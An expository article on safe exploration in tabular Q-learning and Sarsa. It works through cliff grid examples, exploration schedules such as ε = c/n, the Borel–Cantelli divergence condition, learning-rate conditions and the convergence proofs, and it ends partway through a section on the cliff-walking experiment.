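# Safe Exploration in the Limit with Q-Learning and Sarsa

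## Q-learning, Sarsa and the problem of dangerous trials

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. It tries actions without being told which are right, and comes to favour those that have brought higher rewards. Q-learning, which Watkins published in 1989, and Sarsa, which Rummery described in 1994, are two of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table with one entry for each action in each situation, and update a single entry after every step.

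Safe exploration deals with harm during this trial and error. An agent has no evidence about an action it has never tried, so it must sometimes act without being able to predict the outcome, and some outcomes are bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, gives the example of a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to learn what causes crashes. Engineers often avoid this problem by using simulators, recorded data, or filters that block certain commands. The proofs that Q-learning and Sarsa learn the best behaviour require the agent to keep trying every action. This raises the narrower question of whether the agent can do so while the probability of a harmful action shrinks to zero.

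### States, actions and a cliff

The state is the situation the agent is in, and the action is the choice it makes there. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a single number, and puts the agent in the next state. Both may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

The usual illustration is a small grid world with a cliff, ten cells wide and four high. The agent starts in the south-west corner, the goal is in the south-east corner, and the eight cells between them are the cliff. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) gives the agent five actions, which are to move north, south, east or west, or to stay put. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. Every step brings a reward of −1, except that reaching the goal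 brings 0 and falling off the cliff brings −100. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and a new one begins at the start. A fall sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode, which matters for the theory because the agent can always continue after the large penalty.

The agent aims for a large sum of rewards over the whole trip, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, notes that γ can be interpreted as the probability at each step that the task continues to the next. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route through the grid (one move north, nine east, one south) has a value of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹), or about −6.5, because each of the first ten moves has a reward of −1 and the last has a reward of 0.

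A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Stepping south from a cell on the edge and playing perfectly afterwards has a Q-value of −100 + 0.9 × (−6.5), or about −106. The choice of policy makes a large difference near a cliff. Jensen computed the value of each cell in a similar grid under two policies. When the agent moves at random, cells beside the cliff have low values even if the goal is close, because the agent often falls. When it follows the best route, every cell has a high value.

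The agent begins with arbitrary estimates of the Q-values in its table and improves them. The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest current estimate. Once the estimates are correct for the best possible policy, the agent follows that policy by taking the greedy action in every state.

### The two update rules

Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Q-learning corrects the entry for s and a as follows:

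Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket are the reward just received and the discounted value estimate for the best action b in the new state. Their sum is the target, a new estimate of the value of the action just taken. The bracket equals the target minus the old entry, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the old entry.

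Sarsa first lets the agent choose its next action, a′, and then uses the estimate for that action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The name Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action. Only Sarsa(0), the version that looks one step ahead, is relevant here.

A numerical example shows the difference. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and suppose the agent walks east along the cliff from one edge cell, s, to the next, s′, receiving a reward of r = −1. Its current estimate for going east from s is −4. In s′, its estimates are −3 for east, −4 for staying put, −5 for north, −5 for west and −50 for south. The estimate for south is roughly what one early fall would produce at this learning rate.

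Q-learning takes the best estimate in s′, which is −3. The target is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7, and the entry moves halfway there, from −4 to −3.85. The agent's next action does not affect this calculation.

Sarsa's target depends on the next action. If the agent continues east, the target is again −3.7 and the entry again becomes −3.85. If it happens to choose south, the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −46, and the entry drops from −4 to −25. Sarsa therefore lowers the value of the same step east much more when a fall follows it.

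*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) calls Q-learning off-policy and Sarsa on-policy. Q-learning's updates may use actions that the agent never took, so it can estimate the value of optimal behaviour while the agent behaves quite differently. An agent that wandered the grid at random for ever could still learn the best route. Sarsa learns the value of what the agent actually does, including its mistakes and experiments, so its estimates can reach the optimal ones only if the agent's behaviour becomes optimal too.

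### Why the agent has to explore

The simplest way to use the table is to always take the greedy action. Under that policy, a′ is always the action with the highest estimated value, so the two update rules coincide. But a greedy agent may never discover that its table is wrong.

On the cliff grid, this can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal, although it never falls off the cliff either. Suppose every estimate starts at −200, a cautious choice for a world with a cliff, and the agent's first action at the start is to stay put. The target is −1 + 0.9 × (−200) = −181, so the estimate for staying put rises from −200 to −190.5. Staying put now has the highest estimate, so the agent repeats it. Its estimate climbs towards −10, the true value of standing still for ever with a reward of −1 a step. The other four actions keep their initial estimates of −200, so the agent never tries them.

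Better starting values help in this grid. If all entries begin at 0, nearly every trial lowers the entry for the action taken, so the agent moves on to actions it has not tried, including the step off the cliff. But better starting values are not enough when outcomes involve chance. An action that is good on average can do badly on its first few trials, and its entry then stays too low because a greedy agent stops trying it. Singh and colleagues conclude that greedy learning does not reach the optimum in general, although they also list some impressive systems built without explicit exploration, including a world-class backgammon program and a scheduler for space shuttle work. Jensen trained a greedy agent on the cliff world with a related algorithm, and it found a way to the goal. However, it learned almost nothing about cells far from its usual route, and Jensen warns that in more complicated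 environments such agents easily settle on an inferior solution.

The usual fix is ε-greedy exploration. The agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including the greedy one. With m actions, each non-greedy action therefore has probability ε/m, and the greedy action has probability 1 − ε + ε/m. For ε = 0.1 and the five actions of the grid, the greedy action has probability 0.92 and each of the others has probability 0.02.

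These probabilities also give the average effect of exploration on Sarsa. In the cell s′ above, the agent continues east with probability 0.92 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.02, so the average estimate for its next action is

0.92 × (−3) + 0.02 × (−4 − 5 − 5 − 50) = −4.04

and the average target for the step into s′ is −1 + 0.9 × (−4.04), or about −4.6, against −3.7 for Q-learning. As further falls push the estimate for south towards −106, Sarsa's average target drops to about −5.6. Every cell along the edge carries a surcharge of this kind, and together they make a detour through the interior of the grid the better choice for an agent that will go on exploring.

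This agrees with experiments in which, at a fixed ε, the Q-learner walks along the edge and falls more often, while the Sarsa agent keeps its distance. Åslund and colleagues attribute the difference to Sarsa planning two actions ahead per update and Q-learning only one. The update rules suggest a simpler cause, since both look exactly one step ahead and differ only in which action they assume at that next step. Singh and colleagues make the same point with a three-state example in which the best action depends on how much the agent explores. Without exploration, the action that leads towards danger is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. When half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the alternative is worth more, at 58.8 against 58.6. Singh and colleagues note that the margins can be much wider in other environments.

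### Two per cent of visits, for ever

Even after the agent has practised until its table is perfect, it will sometimes step off the cliff if ε stays at 0.1. In any cell on the edge, it ranks south last, with an estimate near −106, far below the other actions. It still steps south on 2% of its visits, because that probability depends only on ε and the number of actions. The estimates determine which action gets probability 0.92, but the other four split the rest equally, so the agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to stand still.

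The shortest route passes nine cells that border the cliff: the start, where the fatal direction is east, and the eight cells along the edge. With a 2% risk of stepping off at each cell, the chance of getting past all nine is 0.98⁹, or about 83%. If we ignore the small detours that exploration also causes, about one trip in six includes a fall, and further training does not lower this rate.

Sarsa's detour reduces falls by reducing visits to the edge. The chance of stepping off on each visit to an edge cell is still 2%, and no route avoids the risk altogether because the start itself borders the cliff. Lowering ε reduces this chance proportionally, to 0.2% at ε = 0.01, but never to zero. The agent also tries every other exploratory action a tenth as often.

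Exploring for a long time and then stopping may well work in a small grid without chance. Where outcomes are random, no fixed number of trials can guarantee that the table ranks the actions correctly, and an agent that stops too early never corrects its errors. Singh and colleagues distinguish decaying exploration, which fades until the agent acts greedily, from persistent exploration, in which some non-greedy actions always keep a positive probability. Decaying exploration lets the agent's behaviour become optimal, but the agent gradually loses its ability to adapt. An agent that explores persistently stays adaptable but never behaves quite optimally, and if one of its actions is a step off a cliff, it will keep having accidents at a steady rate.

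### Safe in the limit

Åslund and colleagues define an action as unsafe if it can take the agent to a state where it is damaged, destroyed or stuck, with a reward below a chosen threshold. An action is also unsafe if it leads to such a state whatever the agent does afterwards. For example, a car that accelerates towards the edge until it can no longer brake in time has already acted unsafely, even if it has not yet received a bad reward. In the grid, the agent can always turn back, so the only unsafe actions are steps off the cliff.

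Åslund (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis with the same title as the preprint, turns this into a condition on a learning agent. For each state in which an unsafe action is possible, add up the probabilities that the agent currently gives to the unsafe actions there. Then take the largest of these sums over all such states:

φ_t = max over states s of [ sum over unsafe actions a of π_t(a | s) ]

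Here π_t(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s at time t. The agent is safe in the limit if φ_t tends to zero as learning goes on. Because φ_t is a maximum, good behaviour in other states cannot offset recklessness in one. The condition concerns only late behaviour, so an agent can meet it however many times it falls during training.

In the cliff grid, no cell has more than one unsafe action. Once an ε-greedy agent has learned to rank that action below the best one in every cell, φ_t equals ε/5. If ε is fixed at 0.1, φ_t stays at 0.02 and the agent is not safe in the limit. An agent that explores this way can be safe in the limit only if ε goes to zero.

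The convergence proofs for both algorithms assume infinite exploration, meaning that the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state, including the step off the cliff. To be safe, the agent would have to stop trying some actions, but it does not know at the outset which ones are dangerous. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a paper on catastrophic risk in a simpler learning problem, treats this as the field's fundamental obstacle. It illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions, one with unlimited upside and the other with unlimited downside. The agent cannot tell them apart until it tries one, unless someone supplies the information from outside.

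Some methods rely on outside information from the start. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), for example, begins with a set of states that the designer has declared safe and builds a policy for collecting experience that stays inside the set, except for a small probability of straying that the method tries to keep low. Such an agent does not try to learn what lies outside the set. Safe exploration in the limit concerns agents that start with less knowledge and must learn from experience which actions to drop.

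Åslund and colleagues posed the problem this way in their 2018 preprint. They wanted an agent that never becomes fully greedy, because an attacker who feeds false data to a wholly predictable agent can steer it into a trap. Their example is a self-driving car that varies its route at random so that nobody can plan an ambush, but whose random choices must never include driving off the road.

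## How fast exploration may shrink, and how many accidents remain

An agent can be safe in the limit and still try every action infinitely often if the probability of dangerous actions shrinks slowly enough. Singh and colleagues work out how slowly in an appendix to their paper, using the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a classical result about sequences of random events.

### When a rare event keeps happening

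Suppose someone tosses a series of coins, and the n-th coin lands heads with probability 1/n. Heads becomes rarer but still comes up infinitely often. If the probability is 1/n² instead, heads comes up only finitely many times. MIT's *Notes from Recitation 2* (2008) trace the difference to the sums of the probabilities. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64.

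These sums are the expected numbers of heads. If the expected number is finite, the chance of infinitely many heads must be zero, since any positive chance would make the expected number infinite. If the sum is infinite, consider the chance that no more heads appear from toss k onwards:

(1 − p_k)(1 − p_{k+1})(1 − p_{k+2}) …

Each factor 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the remaining probabilities. That sum is infinite, so the product is zero. This holds for every k, so with probability 1 another head will come, however long the tosses have gone on. Harvard's *Unit 9* course notes give this proof.

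Multiplying the factors is valid only if the tosses are independent, and a learning agent's choices are not. Each trial changes the table, the table determines which action is greedy, and the greedy action determines the probabilities at the next visit. Without independence, the conclusion can fail. For example, an agent might toss a fair coin on its first visit to a state, then try a certain action at every visit if the coin lands heads and never try it if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the probability of the action is 1/2 at every visit, so the sum is infinite, but there is a 1/2 chance that the agent never tries the action.

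The extended Borel–Cantelli lemma deals with this by using the probability of each event given everything that has happened before it. In the example, these probabilities are all zero once the coin has shown tails, so their sum is finite and the lemma correctly predicts no endless series of trials. For a learning agent, let p_i be the probability that it takes action a on its i-th visit to state s, given its history up to that moment. If it visits s infinitely often, then with probability 1

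the agent takes a in s infinitely often exactly when p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … = ∞.

This is the divergence condition. No schedule can avoid it, because the agent eventually stops trying the action if the probabilities have a finite sum. In *Lecture 9*, Roch (2012) proves the sharper result that, when the sum is infinite, the number of trials divided by the running sum of the probabilities tends to 1. Once this running sum is large, it is therefore a good estimate of the number of trials.

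The agent also has to keep returning to every state. Singh and colleagues derive this from the assumption that the environment is communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Suppose the agent returned infinitely often to only some of the states. Then some action would lead, with positive probability, from one of these states to a state outside this set. The agent takes that action infinitely often, so it would also reach the outside state infinitely often, which contradicts the supposition that it returns only to states in the set.

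### Why ε = c/n is slow enough

Singh and colleagues apply the condition to ε-greedy exploration with ε = c/n, where n is the visit count of the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With m actions, every action has a probability of at least c/(mn) at the n-th visit. Summed over visits, this comes to at least

(c/m) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

The sum of the series in the bracket grows without bound, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Multiplying by c/m does not change this, so the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state. Therefore n goes to infinity in every state, c/n goes to zero, and the agent becomes greedy in the limit. A schedule with both properties is called GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Singh and colleagues use the same lower bound, a constant divided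 by n, to find a GLIE schedule for Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions by their estimated values.

The count n must be kept separately for each state. The lecture slides *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, 2023) give ε = 1/k as an example of a GLIE schedule, where k numbers the successive policies. This schedule can fail if k counts episodes or time steps for the agent as a whole. In the cliff grid, the agent strays into a cell off its preferred route with probability roughly 1/k, and once there it explores with probability roughly 1/k. The chance of both is of the order of 1/k², which has a finite sum over all k, so the agent will at some point stop exploring in that cell. Separate counts avoid this problem because the exploration rate in a cell falls only when the agent visits that cell.

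### Four schedules compared

In this example, a single state has one dangerous action, which the agent takes on the n-th visit with probability 0.1, 0.1/√n, 0.1/n or 0.1/n². In the cliff grid, which has five actions, these probabilities correspond to ε = 0.5, 0.5/√n, 0.5/n and 0.5/n². Singh and colleagues give no accident counts, so the figures here come from arithmetic on the four formulas. They assume that the dangerous action is never the greedy one. Any times the agent tries the action while still ranking it first would add to these counts.

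| Probability at visit n | Probability at the millionth visit | Expected trials by then | Chance of no trial by then | Expected trials over unlimited visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | practically 0 | infinite |
| 0.1/√n | 1 in 10,000 | about 200 | practically 0 | infinite |
| 0.1/n | 1 in 10 million | about 1.4 | about 0.24 | infinite |
| 0.1/n² | 1 in 10 trillion | about 0.16 | about 0.84 | about 0.16 |

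For N visits, the expected number of trials is 0.1 × N under the constant schedule, close to 0.1 × 2√N under 0.1/√n, and close to 0.1 × (ln N + 0.58) under 0.1/n. Under 0.1/n², the expected number never exceeds 0.1 × π²/6.

The constant schedule gives infinite exploration but is not safe in the limit, while 0.1/n² makes the dangerous action vanish but violates the divergence condition. Only 0.1/√n and 0.1/n satisfy both requirements, and they differ by a factor of about 140 in the number of trials. Åslund and colleagues use the slower 1/√n for agents that an operator can interrupt. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also makes exploration fade very slowly in that setting.

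Schedules of the form 0.1/n^k pass the test if k is at most 1 and fail otherwise. In practice, schedules on either side of this border can be almost indistinguishable. By the millionth visit, the expected number of trials is about 1.35 for k = 1.01 and 1.44 for k = 1. Over unlimited visits, the total levels off at about 10 for k = 1.01 and goes to infinity for k = 1, but the growth is extremely slow. Under 0.1/n, each additional expected trial requires the visit count to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and ten expected trials require some 10^43 visits. No agent that anyone builds will run long enough to show the infinite exploration that this schedule produces in the mathematical limit.

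### Exploration that shrinks too fast

The schedule 0.1/n² may look attractive to a designer who cares mainly about safety, since it produces hardly any accidents. The expected number of trials over all time is 0.16, and the chance that the agent never tries the action is

(1 − 0.1/1) × (1 − 0.1/4) × (1 − 0.1/9) × … ≈ 0.84.

The agent loses nothing if the action is a step off a cliff, but it treats any action with a low estimate this way, including one that would have been the best.

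In an invented example, a delivery robot can leave its depot by a road or a footbridge. A trip by road brings a reward of 1, a trip over the bridge brings 2, and both trips end back at the depot. The designer suspects that the bridge is weak, so he or she starts the Q-value estimates at −10 for the bridge and 0 for the road. The bridge is in fact sound. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values are 20 for the bridge and 19 for the road (1 for the trip itself, plus 0.9 × 20 for using the bridge from then on).

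With the schedule 0.1/n², about 84% of such robots never try the bridge. Their estimate for the road settles at 10, the value of taking the road forever, and their estimate for the bridge stays at −10. Both estimates are wrong, and these robots earn half of what they could. More visits to the depot do not help, because almost all of the exploration under this schedule happens in the first few visits.

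The remaining 16% mostly fail as well. Suppose the learning rate is fixed at 0.5 and a robot tries the bridge once, when its estimate for the road has already reached 10. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the entry for the bridge rises from −10 to 0.5, which is still below 10. An earlier trial does no better, because the entry for the bridge then starts from the same −10 and has a lower target. The robot would need several trials to change its mind, and the chance of even a second one is below 1%. (With a learning rate of 1 on the first trial, a single crossing would be enough.)

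Given unlimited time, a robot using 0.1/n is certain to cross the bridge as often as it needs to. But the table shows that about a quarter of robots have still not crossed it once after a million visits to the depot, and about 12% have not after a billion. With 0.1/√n, only about 0.2% of robots have not crossed the bridge after the first thousand visits. This schedule lets the robot discover mistakes in its own table sooner, but the robot also tries every truly dangerous action about 200 times instead of once or twice.

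### The rate of accidents falls, but their number has no limit

An agent that is safe in the limit can still take infinitely many unsafe actions, and it will under any schedule that satisfies the divergence condition.

If the agent keeps exploring every action, the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma shows that accidents never stop, though the gaps between them grow. Åslund and colleagues state one of their results as an agent that avoids unsafe actions "with probability one in the limit". This means that the probability of getting through any single visit unharmed tends to one, but it could be misread as saying that accidents stop at some point.

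How much this matters depends on the environment. In the cliff grid, the agent can continue after every fall, so increasingly rare accidents have little effect on its average reward. If a single accident would destroy a machine, the number of accidents matters more than their frequency, and the agent would not last through the infinite series of trials that the theorem assumes.

The accidents also add up across states. After a million visits to each of the nine cells that border the cliff, the schedule 0.1/n leads to about 13 expected falls, compared with 900,000 under the constant schedule. With 10,000 dangerous states and the same number of visits to each, the 0.1/n schedule would lead to more than 14,000 accidents. About half of them would happen in the first thousand visits to each state. This is partly because the agent uses a lookup table, which stores every state separately, so it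 cannot apply what it learned at one part of the cliff to another.

Separate counts also affect the safety measure φ_t, which is the largest total probability of unsafe actions in any state. For example, an agent may have passed a million times through eight of the nine dangerous cells and only twice through the ninth. The probability of a fall is then 1 in 10 million in each of the eight cells but 1 in 20 at the last visit to the ninth, and φ_t takes the larger value. φ_t therefore shrinks only as fast as the visit count grows in the dangerous state the agent visits least, so an agent can be very safe in the states it visits often long before it is safe by this measure.

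A guarantee on the total number of accidents needs a different method. For example, *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) gives one for a simpler learning problem by accepting a mild loss of optimality.

### What the agent knows about actions it rarely tries

The low accident count under 0.1/n also means that the agent has few trials from which to estimate the value of the dangerous action. By the millionth visit, the expected number of trials is 1.4, and the chance of at most one is about 58%. In the cliff grid, one trial is enough, because a step south always ends in a fall, and one fall lowers the action's entry far below the others. Where outcomes involve chance, an estimate based on one or two trials can easily be wrong.

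An example with invented numbers shows that the effect of a misleading trial depends on its direction. Suppose a walker can take a main path, worth 0 points, or an icy path. On the icy path, the walker gains 10 points nine times out of ten, but slips and loses 100 one time in ten. The icy path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so the main path is better. Each walk is one episode, the learning rate is 0.5, and the estimated values of both paths start at 0.

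Most walkers cross the ice unharmed on their first trial, so their estimate for the icy path rises to 5 and it becomes the greedy action. The walker then takes the icy path on nearly every visit and slips after about ten crossings on average. By then the estimate is close to 10, and the slip lowers it to about −45, so the main path becomes greedy again. Because the walker mistakenly prefers the icy path, it quickly collects the evidence that corrects the mistake, but the decisive evidence is an accident.

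If a slip loses 50 points instead of 100, the icy path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, and the walker ought to take it. Suppose the walker first tries it on visit 1,000 and slips, so its estimate falls from 0 to −25. Two successful crossings would correct this by raising the estimate to −7.5 and then to 1.25. But the walker now takes the icy path only when exploring. With an exploration probability of 0.1/n, the chance of no further trial between visit n and a later visit N is about (n/N)^0.1, which drops to one half only when N is about 1,000 times n. There is therefore about an even chance that the second trial comes only after the millionth visit, and the third would probably take far longer still. At a constant exploration probability of 0.1, the walker would wait ten visits on average for each trial.

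When the agent wrongly believes an action is good, it tests that action at almost every visit, but it tests an action it wrongly believes is bad less and less often. It will still eventually discover the second kind of error if the exploration probabilities have an infinite sum, but it may never do so if the sum is finite.

An agent that wrongly avoids a harmless action loses reward but has no accident, while one that wrongly favours a dangerous action soon has reason to stop. This asymmetry helps safety, but it can hinder learning, because an agent that avoids an action may not get the experience needed to correct its belief about it. The most extreme case is an agent that refuses to take actions it considers too risky. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such a method, in which the agent estimates the risk of each action from its prior beliefs and experience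 and rejects any action above a fixed limit. With a low limit and a pessimistic initial belief, the agent never tried some possibly optimal actions, because their estimated risk always exceeded the limit and it never gathered the experience that could have lowered the estimate.

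## What Q-learning and Sarsa converge to when exploration fades

A GLIE schedule determines how often the agent tries each action, but not what it learns from the trials. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh proved in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (1993) that a Q-learning agent's table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1, and Singh and colleagues later extended the argument to Sarsa. Both theorems require several conditions, including one on the learning rates that a designer can easily violate by letting exploration fade.

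### Conditions on the environment and the table

The environment must have finitely many states and actions. A finite table always has a largest error, and the proofs show that this error shrinks to zero.

The environment must also be communicating, because the agent has to keep returning to each state to correct its entries. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) shows that Q-learning can fail without this condition even when there is almost nothing to learn. In its example, the agent has one action in each state, every reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0, so the correct value is 1 everywhere. If the agent can leave some state for good, the entry for that state may stay wrong forever. The cliff grid meets the condition, but an environment where a robot breaks when it falls does not.

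Rewards may be random, but their variance must be finite, since otherwise the agent cannot average out the noise. If the rewards also have a bounded range, the Q-values do too. With rewards between −100 and 0 and γ = 0.9, no Q-value can be lower than −100/(1 − 0.9) = −1,000. A designer therefore cannot express "never do this" as a reward of minus infinity. With Sarsa, a single fall would set the fatal step's Q-value to minus infinity. If the agent took that step again, the Q-value of the harmless step before it would also become minus infinity, and no later experience could raise either value.

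The agent must store its estimates in a lookup table, so that updating one entry doesn't change the others. It must also take every action infinitely often in every state. When exploration fades, this requires the divergence condition.

### Learning rates that follow the count of each action

The remaining condition concerns the learning rates. Let α_1, α_2, α_3, … be the rates that the agent uses at successive updates of one entry. The theorems require that

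α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … = ∞ and α_1² + α_2² + α_3² + … < ∞.

After k updates, the entry is a weighted average of its initial value and the k targets. The initial value has weight (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)…(1 − α_k). If every learning rate α_i is below 1, this weight tends to zero exactly when the rates have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite, the initial value permanently affects the entry.

The condition on the squares controls noise. At a constant rate of 0.5, the latest target always makes up half of the entry, so the estimate keeps fluctuating when outcomes are random. A rate of 1/k at the k-th update makes the entry the plain average of its targets. This rate satisfies both conditions, as does 1/k^p for any 1/2 < p ≤ 1.

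The choice of p strongly affects the speed of learning. If the delivery robot uses the road on every trip, it earns a reward of 1 each time, and the true value is 10 at γ = 0.9. Each update multiplies the error of its estimate by 1 − 0.1α. With α = 1/k, about 47% of the initial error remains after a thousand updates, and nearly a quarter after a million. With α = 1/k^0.6, about 2% remains after a thousand updates and practically nothing after a million.

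In these formulas, k must count the updates of one particular entry. Suppose the designer uses the time step t instead and sets α = 1/t for the whole table. The robot visits the depot at every step, so t is also the visit count there, and it tries the bridge with probability c/t. The expected sum of the learning rates that it uses for the bridge is then

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = c × π²/6,

which is only about 0.16 for c = 0.1. The robot crosses the bridge infinitely often, but the entry for the bridge freezes. If the first crossing comes at visit 1,000, when the estimate for the road is 10, the target is 11 and the entry rises from −10 to −9.979. The next crossing may come some 20 million visits later, when each update is smaller still by a factor of about 20,000. Exploring at a rate of c/√t does not solve the problem, because the sum of 1/t^1.5 is finite as well. If the learning rate follows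 the count of the action, the first crossing has a rate of 1 and lifts the entry straight to 11, above the road.

Singh and colleagues include this requirement in their notation by setting α_t(s, a) to zero whenever the agent does not take action a in state s, so the infinite sum must come from the trials of that action alone. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, describe such learning rates as local clocks for each state and action, and remark that discounted Q-learning does not need them. That is true if the agent's exploration never fades, because each action then makes up a roughly constant share of all time steps and the rates 1/t still have an infinite sum over its trials. If the share shrinks like c/t, the sum is finite.

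The convergence theorems also depend on discounting. In problems with no natural discount factor, the agent maximises its average reward per step. Chen and Nanda show that a common learning rate of 1/t generally leads to the wrong solution there, even with constant exploration. The proofs in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) require the agent to update every entry with strictly positive long-run frequency. Under a GLIE schedule, the frequency of every action that ends up non-greedy goes to zero, so these proofs do not cover an agent whose exploration fades.

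### Why the errors shrink

Suppose every entry in a Q-learning table is within 10 points of its optimal value. Each update moves an entry towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Changing each number in a set by at most 10 changes their maximum by at most 10, so with γ = 0.9 the average target is within 9 points of the optimal value. Once the agent has updated every entry often enough, all of them are within about 9 points, so the next average targets are within about 8.1 points, and so on. After 22 such rounds, the largest error is below 1 point.

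The individual targets are noisy, but the noise averages out under the conditions on learning rates and variance. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh combine the two parts by treating Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy samples. Their proof holds whatever probabilities the agent uses to choose its actions, as long as it keeps trying all of them. The Q-learning table therefore converges to the optimal values under any schedule with infinite exploration.

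For Sarsa, Singh and colleagues split the target into the Q-learning target and a correction:

r + γ · Q(s′, a′) = [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) ] + γ · [ Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The last bracket is zero if the next action is greedy, and negative if the agent explores and picks an action with a lower estimate. Let c_t be the largest average size of this correction for any entry. Then

average error of the target ≤ γ × largest current error + c_t.

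If c_t stayed at a constant c, this inequality would guarantee only that the largest error falls to c/(1 − γ), which is 10c for γ = 0.9. The errors are guaranteed to go to zero only if c_t does too.

The edge cell from the earlier example shows how large c_t can be. After many falls, the four non-greedy actions there are worth 1, 2, 2 and 103 points less than the best one, and each is chosen with probability ε/5. The average correction is 0.9 × (ε/5) × 108, or about 19.4 × ε, and nearly all of it comes from the step off the cliff. For ε = 0.1, the correction is about 1.9, so if this cell has the largest correction, the inequality allows a lasting error of 19 points. Under the schedule ε = 0.5/n, the correction is about 0.01 at the thousandth visit.

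Under a GLIE schedule, the probability of non-greedy actions goes to zero in every state. For c_t to vanish, the gaps between the estimates must also stay bounded, since growing gaps could otherwise offset the shrinking probability. Singh and colleagues prove that they do by comparing Sarsa with two other learners that update the same entries in the same order. One is ordinary Q-learning, whose estimates are always at least as high as Sarsa's. The other uses the lowest estimate in the next state instead of the highest, so its estimates are always at least as low as Sarsa's. Both learners converge, so Sarsa's estimates stay bounded.

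### Convergence of values and convergence of behaviour

An agent can learn the optimal Q-values and still choose poor actions. The table below therefore covers the learned values and the agent's behavior separately, assuming that all the other conditions hold.

| Algorithm and exploration | What the Q-values approach | What the agent ends up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε fixed | the optimal values | the optimal actions, interrupted by exploration at a constant rate |
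| Q-learning, GLIE schedule | the optimal values | the optimal actions |
| Sarsa, ε fixed | the best values possible for an agent that explores at this rate | the actions that suit such an agent, with exploration at a constant rate |
| Sarsa, GLIE schedule | the optimal values | the optimal actions |

If two actions are equally good in the limit, the agent may keep switching between them without losing reward. Optimal behaviour is safe in the limit only if no optimal action is unsafe, which depends on the rewards.

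The theorems do not say how fast the algorithms converge. Nanda and Chen derive rates for Q-learning with a changing policy, separately for the Q-table and for the behaviour. Their agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise uses a softmax rule, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates. A temperature τ controls how evenly the rule spreads these probabilities. In their main theorems, ε, τ and the learning rate are constant, although they note that most of the analysis extends to values that change over time.

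For the table, the number of steps needed to reach an average error of ξ grows roughly like 1/ξ², as it does for Q-learning with a fixed policy. The bound depends much more strongly on exploration, because it contains the factor (m/ε)^(4r + 2), where m is the number of actions and r is a number of steps within which the agent can get from any state to any other. In the cliff grid, r is at least 12, the distance from the start to the top right-hand corner. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by at least 2^50, or about 10^15. An upper bound this large is a poor guide to how long the agent would take, and it gives a designer no assurance that an agent with fading exploration learns in a reasonable time. In simulations, Nanda and Chen found slower convergence with a changing policy than with a fixed one.

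Their bound on the error of the behaviour adds terms to the error of the table, and these terms shrink only if ε and τ do. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all values lie between −10 and 10. At ε = 0.01, the term for random exploration alone still allows an error of about 3.5. Exploring less reduces these terms but slows the learning of the table.

These results do not cover ε-greedy exploration, which corresponds to a temperature of exactly zero. Nanda and Chen's analysis requires a policy that changes smoothly with the estimates, but the greedy action switches abruptly when one estimate overtakes another. They know of no finite-time analysis for the ε-greedy case. For the schedule ε = c/n, the proof therefore shows eventual convergence but not how fast it happens.

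### Why Sarsa keeps away from the cliff, and when it comes back

The standard textbook cliff-walking experiment uses a slightly larger grid, twelve cells wide and four high, with four actions, no discounting and the same penalties for steps and falls. Both agents train for 500 episodes with ε fixed at 0.1. After the early episodes, Q-learning earns around −50 per episode and Sarsa around −25. Q-learning has by then learned the values of the shortest route, which would earn −13 without exploration, while Sarsa takes a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

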